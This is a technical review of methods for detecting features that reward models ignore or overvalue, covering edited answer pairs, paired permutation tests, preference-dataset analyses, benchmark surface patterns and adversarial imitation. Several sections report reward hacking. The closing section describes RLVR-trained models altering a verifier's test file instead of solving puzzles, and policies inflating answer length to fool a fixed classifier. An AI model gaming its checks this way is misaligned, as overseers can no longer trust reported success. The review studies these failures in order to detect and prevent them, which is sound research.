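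Two language models that judged 50 of the study's response pairs nevertheless gave the edits an average of more than 9 out of 10 for changing only what they should. High marks from a language model therefore don't guarantee that an edit left everything else unchanged. An easy additional check is to reverse each edit and see whether the original score returns. When Reber and colleagues did this for the sentiment of answers from a public preference dataset, the scores did not return to their original distribution.

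Another approach is to make many different edits and look for what they have in common. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to recognise how features such as length and confidence change a reward model's internal activations. The training includes a separate term for changes that all the rewrites share, so that the network doesn't attribute these to length or confidence. Someone with edits of 20 features could do a simple version of this by comparing the reward change for each feature with the typical change for edits of features that shouldn't matter.

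### What edited pairs have found in reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the last two checks. It studies five features that language models tend to overuse: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and used double rewriting to create two answers to each, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference. Four reward models then scored the same pairs, and three commercial language models judged them.

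Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed with it most on jargon and vagueness, on more than 50% of pairs, because they chose the answers with more of these features much more often than people did. They did best on list formatting, which people also like, disagreeing on only about 13% of pairs. On average, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12) but positively with a strong reward model's preference (+0.36), which is clear evidence of over-reliance.

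The results for sycophancy are harder to interpret. The reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, so they may have been nearly evenly split on many of these pairs. When people are evenly split on a pair, the majority vote of three judges is random, and even a perfect reward model would disagree with it half the time. Interpreting a disagreement rate therefore requires an estimate of how often people disagree with each other.

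The same design could reveal neglect if it tested different features. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose features that models were likely to overvalue. Suppose they had instead varied whether an answer included a warning, and 80% of people preferred the warning. The majority of three judges would have chosen the version with a warning in 90% of pairs, while a reward model that ignored warnings might have favoured neither version consistently. The test would also need to record the size of each score change. The study counts how often the score rises, and a negligible preference for longer answers could raise it by 0.01 every time a warning was added, making the model appear to favour warnings strongly.

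Bharadwaj and colleagues also used edited answers to try to stop reward models from overvaluing features. They trained the models further on pairs in which the worse answer had been given more of one of five features, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement rose for two of the features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the models had not favoured these two more than people did. Training a model to resist a feature without first comparing its preferences with people's can therefore introduce a new error.

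### Estimating the weight of each feature

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much a reward model responds to each of 19 features without editing most of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo labeled every answer in a public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs. The reward model was supposed to learn two of the features, helpfulness and harmlessness, but might also learn the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, by accident. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward when the prompt and the other listed features stayed the same.

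The reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text before training on the dataset and 2.09 points higher afterwards, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the model still rewarded it. Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone. The reward model's agreement with people's choices dropped by three percentage points, to 71%, and only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect.

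This method could detect neglect, because a weight near zero would mean that the reward model had failed to learn the target feature. But an unlisted feature can give a neglected one a false weight, as clarity did for warnings in the earlier example. Labelling mistakes can instead shrink a real weight. If the labelling model makes as many mistakes as the judge in the earlier example, and half the answers have a warning, a true weight of 1.39 shrinks to 0.98. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. A weight near zero is therefore a reason to edit the feature and measure again, rather than proof of neglect.

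The regression also assumes that each target matters. Everyone may agree that harmlessness does, but for a newly discovered feature, such as saying when to see a doctor, only people's judgements of edited pairs can show how much weight it should have.

### Methods that cannot show neglect

He and colleagues use a language model to propose the features. This model, the explainer, takes two answers that a reward model has scored and describes a feature that may have made one score higher. Another language model adds this feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if adding the feature raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. The researchers use the results to train the explainer to write descriptions that pass more often.

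They tested several explainers on three reward models, with three descriptions for each of 300 new pairs. Only 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' descriptions passed in both directions, even though these explainers had been trained to write descriptions that pass. Some failures may be due to poor edits, but the result suggests that a plausible description of a difference may not explain the reward.

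From 50 pairs scored by one of the reward models, they identified six features that seemed to raise the score without improving the answer, including padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. Further training against such features raised that model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.7% on a test of resistance to reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task well). Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the features.

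This procedure finds features that the reward model relies on too much, but it discards every feature that leaves the reward unchanged, including the ones the model ignores. The discarded descriptions could be a useful starting point for finding them. If editing one of those features changes people's judgement, the reward model has probably missed something.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a formal statistical test. It uses pairs of answers in which the better one is known, and calculates each reward model's confidence in that answer from the Bradley-Terry formula. It then alters the prompts or answers in ten ways that should make little difference, such as adding typing errors or replacing words with synonyms, and recalculates the confidence. The test assumes that if an alteration has no effect on average, a rise in confidence is as likely as a fall of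 the same size, so the p-value is calculated by randomly flipping the signs of the changes many times. A correction for multiple testing limits the false discovery rate over the ten alterations.

On chat questions, replacing words with synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 of 26 reward models, and translating the answers significantly reduced that of 22. Zang and colleagues also trained language models with ten of the reward models under similar alterations. Reward models whose confidence dropped more tended to produce worse language models (rank correlation of −0.88).

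The test detects reward models whose scores change when they shouldn't, so it can't find features that a model wrongly ignores. A tester could apply the same method to edits that people do care about and check whether the reward changes by less than people's judgement warrants. This would formally test whether a model neglects a named feature, but someone would still have to think of the feature first.

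### The missing experiment

A search turned up no study that runs a formal two-sample test between a reward model's favoured outputs and human-approved ones in order to find ignored features. The parts exist, but how well they work together on a reward model is unknown. A convincing trial would need a reward model with a known omission, so that the researchers could tell whether the procedure had found the right answer. It could run as follows:

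1. Train two reward models on the same preference data, but for one of them leave out every pair in which only one answer contains a warning. This model gets no direct evidence about warnings. Use edits to confirm that it ignores them and that the other model doesn't.
2. Have one chatbot write four answers to each of a set of new prompts. A person picks one of the four, and so does each reward model, with probability proportional to exp(r), so that the models' choices are about as sharp as people's.
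3. Compare each reward model's picks with people's, calculating p-values by swapping the labels within prompts.
4. Have someone who doesn't know about the omission describe any difference and confirm the description on new prompts.
5. Edit the features in the confirmed descriptions, and measure the change in reward and in people's judgement.

People and reward models choose from the same answers, so neither a checkerboard nor a habit of the writers can separate the two samples. If half of the chatbot's answers have a warning, and people value a warning at ln 4 and nothing else, they will pick an answer with a warning 74% of the time. The faulty reward model will do so 50% of the time. Detecting this gap with 80% power takes about 50 prompts if the researchers test only warnings, and about 110 if they test 20 features and correct for multiple comparisons. A classifier would need more prompts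 if the feature weren't specified in advance.

The procedure should flag the faulty model but not the other one. Repeating the trial with rarer omissions, and with features that usually accompany something the model does capture, would show where the procedure stops working.

Comparing samples would also need to outperform a simpler method. A language model can list 200 properties that people might want in an answer, edit answers to change each property, and record which edits leave the reward unchanged. People then judge only those edits. This requires no approved answers or two-sample test, so comparing samples is worth the extra work only if it finds ignored features that are missing from such a list.

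## Testing preference data

Many developers already have human judgements as preference data, the pairs of chosen and rejected answers that reward models learn from. A reward model can also choose from each held-out pair, so people and the model select from the same answers. Pairing changes how the tester calculates the p-value and limits which features the data can be used to test.

### Swapping labels within pairs

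The two answers in a pair are not independent, because they respond to the same prompt. If one answer to a medical question includes a warning, the other probably does too.

Suppose the tester has 1,000 pairs of answers. Both answers carry a warning in 400 pairs, neither does in 450, and exactly one does in the other 150. In those 150 pairs, people choose the answer with the warning 90 times. Overall, 490 chosen answers and 460 rejected ones carry a warning. A test that treats the chosen and rejected answers as two independent samples of 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.18.

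The correct test compares the two answers within each pair. If people's choices didn't depend on what the answers contain, each answer in a pair would be equally likely to be labelled "chosen". The tester therefore swaps the two labels in each pair with probability 1/2, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. Swapping has no effect on the 850 pairs whose answers match on warnings, so the test is equivalent to checking whether 90 heads in 150 tosses would be surprising for a fair coin. The p-value is about 0.014 by the normal approximation and 0.018 by the exact binomial test. The unpaired test misses the preference because it treats differences between prompts as noise, although they affect both answers in a pair alike.

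Ignoring the pairing can also exaggerate the evidence. If the tester keeps only the 150 informative pairs, 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones carry a warning. An unpaired test then gives a p-value of 0.0005, which is too small because the test counts every choice twice.

The same swapping works for MMD, or for a classifier's scores on held-out pairs. Swapping each pair's labels separately assumes that the choices are independent, which may be false when each person judges many pairs. In the worst case, 15 people judge ten pairs each, and nine always choose the warning while six never do. That is still 90 choices out of 150, but it is only weak evidence about people in general (p = 0.61). The tester can account for this dependence by swapping the labels on all of a person's pairs together.

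### Comparing people's choices with the model's

In the same 150 pairs, suppose the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with a warning 76 times. This is no detectable preference (p = 0.87). It is tempting to conclude that people care about warnings and the model ignores them. But one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the two differ. The tester has to compare the choices directly:

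| | Model chooses the warning | Model chooses the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose the warning | 46 | 44 | 90 |
| People choose the other answer | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 76 | 74 | 150 |

The test uses only the 74 pairs on which people and the model disagree, because the 76 on which they agree (46 + 30) don't show whether one favours warnings more than the other. In 44 of the 74, only people choose the warning, and in 30, only the model does. If people and the model favoured warnings equally, both kinds of disagreement would be equally likely. A split of 44 to 30 gives a p-value of about 0.10 (0.13 by the exact test). This is McNemar's test, which again swaps labels within pairs, this time the labels "person" and "model".

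People choose the warning 9 percentage points more often than the model does, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 20 points. The data are therefore consistent with a model that chooses the warning as often as people do, or about 20 points less often. If the true rates were those in the table, the tester would need about 440 informative pairs to detect the difference with 80% power.

The number of disagreements matters as much as the number of pairs. If the model agreed with people on 120 of the 150 pairs and the other 30 split 22 to 8, the gap would still be 14 choices, but the p-value would be about 0.01.

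As with edited answers, counting the model's choices treats a negligible preference the same as a strong one. Using the Bradley-Terry probabilities avoids this. Suppose the model's probabilities that people will choose the warning add up to 76 over the 150 pairs. If those probabilities were right, the number of times people chose the warning would have a standard deviation of at most 6.1, so 90 would be at least 2.3 standard deviations too many (p of about 0.02 or less). This test is more sensitive because only the people's choices are subject to chance.

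Even then, the shortfall may come from another feature that often accompanies warnings, so the tester still has to edit answers to find out whether the model ignores the warnings themselves.

### When the prompts are different

Swapping requires both answers to respond to the same prompt. When a tester has approved answers to one set of prompts and model answers to another, they can use a conditional two-sample test, which tests whether the two sources would give the same distribution of answers to any given prompt. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) provides a general theory of these tests.

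Their first result limits tests that condition on a continuous variable, such as a prompt's embedding. If such a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every pair of continuous distributions that satisfies the null hypothesis, its power is also at most 5% against every alternative. Roughly, this is because no prompt occurs twice, so any difference between the groups could be due to tiny differences between their prompts. A useful test therefore needs a further assumption, for example that similar prompts get similar answers.

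Lee and colleagues then offer two ways to build such a test. One is to test whether an answer is independent of its source, given the prompt. The many existing tests of conditional independence assume that the number of answers from each source is random, but here it is fixed. The researchers therefore draw the group sizes at random from a binomial distribution with a slightly smaller total, keep that many answers from each group, and run the test on those. With 200 answers in each group and a tuning parameter of 0.05, their formula keeps 323 of the 400. With 1,000 in each group, it keeps about 1,820 of the 2,000. In the rare case that a drawn size is larger than the group itself, the procedure doesn't reject the null hypothesis.

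The other way is to reweight one group so that its prompts match those of the other. If f₁ and f₂ are the densities of the prompts x in the two groups, each item in the second group gets the weight

r(x) = f₁(x)/f₂(x).

Suppose that 40% of the approved answers and 20% of the model answers are to medical prompts, and that in both sets 80% of medical answers and 10% of other answers contain warnings. Warnings then appear in 38% of approved answers and 24% of model answers, only because the mix of prompts differs. To correct for this, medical model answers get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and the others get 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weighted share of warnings in the model answers is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 38%, the same as in the approved answers.

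The tester can then apply a weighted version of a classifier or kernel test. In practice, the weights are unknown, so the method works only as well as the tester's estimates of them. A classifier given only the prompts can estimate the weights, just as a classifier of answers estimates the log ratio.

The negative result applies to two independent samples. When both sources answer the same prompts, swapping labels within prompts gives a valid test without assuming anything about similar prompts. This is another reason to match the prompts whenever possible.

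### What preference data can measure

In the example, 850 of the 1,000 pairs reveal nothing about warnings, either to the test or to a reward model in training. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, distinguish between the preferences that a dataset can measure, which concern features that differ between the two answers, and the preferences that it expresses, which concern features that predict people's choices. Their method finds both without a list of features prepared in advance:

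1. Turn each answer into a text embedding and subtract one embedding from the other. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features of which about four are active for each pair. A positive value means that the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value means that the second does.
2. Show a language model five pairs with large values of a feature and ask it to describe the difference. Have another language model apply the description to 300 other pairs, and keep the description only if its labels correlate significantly with the feature's values.
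3. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature changes the probability that people choose an answer, holding the difference in length constant.

The first two steps need no human choices, so a developer can find out what a set of answers could measure before paying people to judge the answers.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: LMArena (votes by visitors to a website that compares chatbots), Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in each dataset had a description that passed the check.

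These few features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. Averaged over the datasets, they achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement. Some of the remaining third of the reward model's improvement could come from features that people care about but the list omits.

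There is also some evidence that the features reflect people's actual reasons. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. In 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to propose principles that explain individual choices. When Movva and colleagues took ten features from each method on five datasets, 43 of their own 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the earlier method's 50. In a regression that included both sets, 34 and 21 were significant, so each method found some things the other missed.

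The preferences vary a great deal between datasets. The table shows how much a feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature | Change | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
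| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the negative result for sustainability, since three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described their politics as centre or left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who asked about it.

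### Features that never varied

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values, but the two datasets can measure different preferences because their answers vary in different ways. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, which differ in style, tone and whether they engage with the question at all. Community Alignment asked one language model for four answers with diverse values. Those answers differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options, but their style is fairly consistent. A reward model trained only on Community Alignment would therefore get less evidence about refusals than one trained on PRISM.

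This can also happen when a feature varies in only a few pairs. Suppose that only 20 of 10,000 training pairs differ in whether a response includes a warning, and that people choose the response with the warning in 80% of those pairs. Giving warnings no weight adds about 0.19 to the training loss for each of the 20 pairs, or 3.9 in total, while the loss over all pairs would be around 6,000. Correcting the omission would barely lower the loss, so training may not correct it, even though people strongly prefer warnings.

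Counting the training pairs in which exactly one answer has a feature can help explain why a reward model ignores it. If there are very few, developers need new pairs that differ in the feature, because collecting more judgements on the same kinds of pairs would not help. If there are many and people's choices clearly favour the feature, the problem is more likely to be in the reward model or its training.

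The tester should count the feature directly instead of relying on its absence from an automatic list. In Community Alignment, the autoencoder found 24 distinct, well-described features when set to learn 32, and 72 when set to learn 128. The longer list hardly improved predictions of people's choices, but a feature that is rare in the data can still matter.

### Refusals in LMArena

The strongest preference that Movva and colleagues found in LMArena was against refusals. In the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, one answer correctly refuses a toxic request, and voters overwhelmingly chose the other, which often contains unsafe content.

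To see what this does to a reward model, the researchers fine-tuned one with 3 billion parameters on the LMArena votes and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The model's accuracy on the safety questions was 8.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and retrained the model. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. The model still failed most of the safety questions, but the experiment shows that a small, identifiable group of votes caused much of the problem.

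The original model learned the voters' preferences about refusals, so comparing its choices with theirs could find no difference there. Before using chosen answers as positive examples, the tester has to decide whether the reward model should follow these people and these choices.

Movva and colleagues also recalculated the LMArena ratings after reversing such votes, and the ratings of 16 of the 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

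### Surface patterns in RewardBench 2

Benchmarks for reward models also consist of preference data, and a model might do well on them by using superficial patterns. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model propose such patterns as short pieces of code, for example a check for more than 300 words. The code can be run on every answer, so no judge has to decide whether an answer fits. They then use Fisher's exact test, a standard test for tables of counts, to check whether each pattern is more common among chosen or rejected answers. A pattern has to pass this test with a limit on the false discovery rate, and pass again on held-out data.

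They applied this to the six parts of RewardBench 2. An odds ratio of 6.4 in the table means the odds of rejection are 6.4 times as high for answers with the pattern as for those without it.

| Part | Patterns that passed | Example | More common among | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | An apology | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
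| Factuality | 3 | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | None of 95 candidates | | |

Not all of these findings point to faults in the benchmark. The largest odds ratio, 161, was for refusing a request for personal information, which the benchmark is presumably meant to reward. The lack of findings for precise instruction following may mean that this part of the benchmark has no superficial patterns, or that the code could not express them. Fisher's test treats the answers as independent, so it ignores that chosen and rejected answers share a prompt.

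Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model on these patterns, so the results describe only the data. Their work on another task shows that a model may not rely on every pattern in the data. They found ten patterns in a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, then edited each pattern out and measured the change in two trained classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six.

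The pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.0) did not pass the test for either classifier. But the test had only 27 edited examples and a power of about 0.34. The edits lowered the predicted probability by an average of 7.4 percentage points, more than the 6.7 points for a pattern that passed on BERT with 75 examples. The result is therefore better read as inconclusive than as evidence that the classifiers ignore the pattern.

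### Finding gaps in demonstrations and asking about them

Preference pairs may leave a feature unclear when it hardly varies between the two answers, whereas demonstrations may leave it unclear when it varies widely, because the demonstrator wasn't controlling it. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at distances of 28, 30 and 32 centimetres, they were probably paying attention to the distance. If the distances are 10, 30 and 50 centimetres, they may not care about it, or, as in the earlier example, they may have been thinking only about spills.

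*Robots That Know What to Ask* tests for neglected features by comparing each feature's variance across the demonstrations with two simulated reference distributions, one in which the demonstrator tries to control the feature and one in which the demonstrator doesn't. It then finds the set of neglected features that best explains all the variances. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task beforehand, since these vary widely too. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. The learning algorithm gives the new demonstrations more influence on the named feature and the original ones more influence on the rest.

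In simulations with a robot arm carrying coffee, this generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. The researchers then tested a real arm with 12 people. To isolate the effect of the explanation, they supplied the right feature instead of having the robot detect it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed what it would do. Naming the feature had no significant effect on workload, and people didn't clearly prefer it.

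Most of the improvement seems to have come from how the algorithm weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers gave the new demonstrations the same special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Without that weighting, the reward got worse even when the robot named the feature. The weighting is justified only if the demonstrator attended to that feature, and there is no basis for assuming this unless the robot asked about it. Some people also misunderstood the request and moved closer to the laptop to show a safe working distance, while others moved as far away as possible.

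*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up, has the robot show a person two movements and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it learned about the features that people demonstrated well and starts again without an estimate for the neglected ones. It then chooses the question that should be most informative, which tends to be one where the two movements differ in a neglected feature. In simulations, the average reward after five questions was 13.0% higher than with standard question selection, and the largest advantage in any setting was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, both the new starting point and an explanation of which feature to focus on significantly improved the learned reward. Here too, the researchers supplied the neglected feature.

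The same approach should suit chatbots. If the training pairs never differed in their warnings, developers can create pairs that do and ask people to choose. But they should be careful about telling people what to look at. In some simulations by Merker and colleagues, directing attention to one neglected feature helped at first and then made the reward worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature. People who know that a question is about warnings may favour them more than they would in ordinary use, so at least some of the pairs should have no explanation and should also differ in other features.

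Both robot studies begin with a short list of features, four of which are relevant in most of the experiments. The robot can discover that people neglected a feature on the list, but it can't ask about one that nobody included.

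## What the test cannot see, and models trained to pass it

When the samples in a two-sample test are too small to show a difference, the tester can collect more answers, but some differences stay hidden at any sample size.

### Features missing from the representation

Suppose a tester compares photographs of burritos that people approved with photographs of burritos that a system made, and the system's burritos contain a poison that doesn't change their appearance. The two sets of photographs have the same distribution, so neither more photographs nor a better classifier of them would reveal the poison. A chemical analysis of one burrito would reveal it.

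Adding measurements helps only until something gets around those too. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to put food in a room, where a camera, a scale and a human observer check the result. A fake sandwich with the right weight and appearance would pass all three checks. They doubt that ever more elaborate sensors would be enough for a highly capable system, and suggest looking at what a situation implies about later observations. For example, moving the camera would show that a picture of a sandwich is flat. A tester can do something similar with chatbot answers by running the code in an answer or looking up its sources, then recording the result as a feature.

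The classifier can also be too simple to use what the representation contains. Wiliński and colleagues describe each answer by eight numbers: helpfulness, harmlessness, length and five topic proportions. Their classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it detects a difference only if the average of at least one of these differs between the groups. Suppose that clarity, warnings and cited sources each appear in half of the answers in both groups. In the model's answers the three are independent, but approved answers always have none or exactly two. Each pair of features then appears together in 25% of the answers in both groups, so a classifier of this kind does no better than chance. A classifier that could use all three features together would be right 75% of the time.

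### Features that never vary

Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a neural network that the US army trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to measure brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a similar case in his laboratory, where a classifier identified types of bug by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which changed from day to day.

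A two-sample test on new photographs from the same two days would not find the fault. The network would pick out the sunny photographs, which all show Soviet tanks, and these would match the real examples. The samples would differ only if the pool included an American tank in sunshine. The tester can find or make such a picture and see how the network rates it.

### Flaws that the approved examples share

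Suppose the recommended dose of a medicine changed last year, but both the experts who write the approved answers and the people whose judgements trained the reward model gave the old dose. Both samples then contain the same mistake, so the model passes the test. If only a tenth of the approved answers gave the old dose, a model that never gave it would differ from them, and a large enough test would flag that model even though it gives the correct dose.

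More answers from the same experts can't solve this. Someone has to check the approved answers against better information, such as the current guidelines.

### Why a pass does not carry over to stronger optimisation

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program such as a set of software tests gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the set of wrong answers the program accepts stays fixed during training, while the probability that the model produces one of them changes. A two-sample test depends on that probability, so its result applies only to the stage of training the samples came from.

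Researchers disagree about how much the probability grows. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts the view that any exploitation of the errors comes from the starting model with the view that training amplifies a trace of it. The paper describes RLVR as a filter that makes accepted answers more probable without changing their probabilities relative to each other. If a starting model gives 30% right answers and 1% wrong ones that the program accepts, such a filter can raise the share of those wrong answers to at most 1/31, or about 3%. The paper also argues that learning shared across prompts can suppress or amplify the exploitation.

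A reward model's scores are graded, so errors can grow much further. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to answers that cite many sources, whether or not the sources exist. In the base distribution, one answer in 10,000 has a long list of invented sources and scores 3 points higher than the others. The table shows the effect of reweighting the base distribution by exp(r/β), where a smaller β means stronger selection.

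| Sampling | Answers with invented sources | Chance that 200 model samples include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.01% | 2% |
| β = 1 | 0.2% | 33% |
| β = 0.5 | 3.9% | over 99% |
| β = 0.25 | 94% | almost 100% |

A tester who draws 200 samples at β = 1 will probably see no invented sources, but if a developer then trains a policy at β = 0.25, nearly all of its outputs will contain them.

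Testing at several levels of optimisation shows how fast a fault is growing. In this example, the log odds of an invented list rise linearly with 1/β, so the tester can use the shares at β = 1 and β = 0.5 to predict the 94% share before anyone optimises that strongly. Measuring a share of 0.2% takes around 10,000 model samples, but these are easy to generate, and the measurement needs no approved answers once the tester knows what to look for. The prediction depends on how accurate the exponential formula is, and if a fault never appears in the base model, there is no trend to extrapolate.

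### Turning the test into a reward

If a test can detect that a model's answers differ from approved ones, a developer may want to train the model until it passes. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) do this with images. Lopez-Paz and Oquab observe that the discriminator in a GAN is a classifier two-sample test, and the generator is trained so that the discriminator cannot tell its images from real ones. Adversarial imitation applies the same idea to behaviour, with the discriminator's score as the reward.

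The discriminator has to keep learning while the policy trains against it. *Echo-N1* (2025) rewarded a chatbot whenever a language model judged its output more likely to be human than machine-written. The reward kept rising while the output became strange. When Wiliński and colleagues trained a policy against a fixed classifier, the same kind of failure made its answers grow to 1,480 tokens. By the end, the classifier's AUC on held-out prompts was 0.076, so it rated the policy's answers as more expert-like than the expert demonstrations about 92% of the time. A tester who reused that classifier and checked only whether it did better than chance would have passed the model.

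When they instead refitted the classifier to the policy's recent answers throughout training, the average answer length stayed near 648 tokens and the AUC near 0.54. A language model judge preferred this policy's answers to the original model's in 85.8% of decided comparisons, compared with 58.1% for the policy trained against the fixed classifier. Refitting made almost no difference when they removed length from the features (84.6% and 83.7%), so it helped here mainly by stopping the policy from exploiting length. *GLARE* (2026) also keeps its discriminator up to date by training it to rank a real continuation of a meeting above several written by the current model.

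### Telling items apart and making them

Taylor and colleagues doubted that this kind of training would work for complex tasks, because a system may be far better at telling items apart than at making them. They imagine a system that has to make screwdrivers but can't match the exact shades of paint on the examples. A good discriminator would recognise all of its screwdrivers by their colour. A normal screwdriver and a tiny one would then both score close to zero, so the system would get little extra reward for making the normal one.

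Language models can show a gap of this kind. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models learned to accurately distinguish valid from invalid Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start) but could not generate a single valid cycle.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposes measuring the gap by comparing a model's average answer with the best of N answers, as chosen by its discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues ran a similar comparison. Their classifiers were good at telling expert demonstrations from another model's answers. But when the classifiers chose the best of 16 answers from that model, the judge preferred the choice to a random alternative only 58.2% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers think the 16 answers were probably too similar. This is close to the problem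 with the paint, since a classifier can't select for a quality that none of the candidates have.

### How capable the discriminator must be

A weak discriminator has the opposite problem. In a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor asked whether the discriminator has to be smarter than the imitator, and if so, by how much. A less capable discriminator could miss subtle differences between the imitator's output and a person's. For example, if it can detect bad grammar but not wrong content, training will produce grammatical answers that may be false.

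Even a distinguisher with greater general ability than the model may miss a difference. Taylor and colleagues note that plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. A person may be much more capable than a system that writes novels and still not notice that it copied one, because the evidence is in another book. Detecting a particular difference may depend more on information than on intelligence.

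A discriminator with too few parameters can miss a lack of variety in a generator's output. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that a discriminator with p parameters cannot reliably distinguish a distribution from a random sample of about p/ε² items drawn from it, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the largest gap in average score that counts as negligible. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, a generator could go undetected while producing only about 100 million stored items. Showing the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its capacity.

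A much simpler check, from *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), can find this fault. A program picks out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch of generated images, and a person looks for duplicates among them. If batches of size s often contain duplicates, the generator probably produces only about s² distinct images. A batch of 118 from the generator that copies 10,000 stored screwdriver images has an even chance of containing a duplicate. The check can underestimate variety if the generator produces one image very often, but that would also be a fault.

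This does not answer Taylor's question in general. A discriminator that is too weak misses faults, and one that is too strong may reject everything the imitator can make.

### Adding a discriminator to verifiable rewards

Recent experiments have had more success than the paint example would suggest. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) combine RLVR with a discriminator that learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own output. If an output passes the verifier, its reward is the discriminator's probability that it is a demonstration; otherwise, the reward is zero. They call the method VARL and test it on three tasks.

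| Task | Demonstrations | Measure | Before | VARL | RLVR alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in programs | Human fixes | Programs that pass all tests | 50% | 65% | Similar accuracy, but it tended to rewrite the whole program |
| Writing stories | Human stories from Reddit | Wins against human stories | 2% | 22% | Slightly more wins, but over half the stories had an ominous tone (10% of human stories do) |
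| Number puzzles with a flawed verifier | Solutions by the model o4-mini | Puzzles really solved | 20% | 60% | It altered the verifier's test instead of solving the puzzle |

The number puzzles measure reward hacking directly. The model has to return its solution along with an unchanged test file, but it can earn the reward by changing the test. Damani and colleagues define the hacking rate as the share of outputs that earn the reward minus the share that solve the puzzle. This rate was above 96% for RLVR, even with penalties for moving away from the starting model, and 1% for VARL. They suggest that these token-by-token penalties failed because a hacked output can reuse most of the starting model's tokens.

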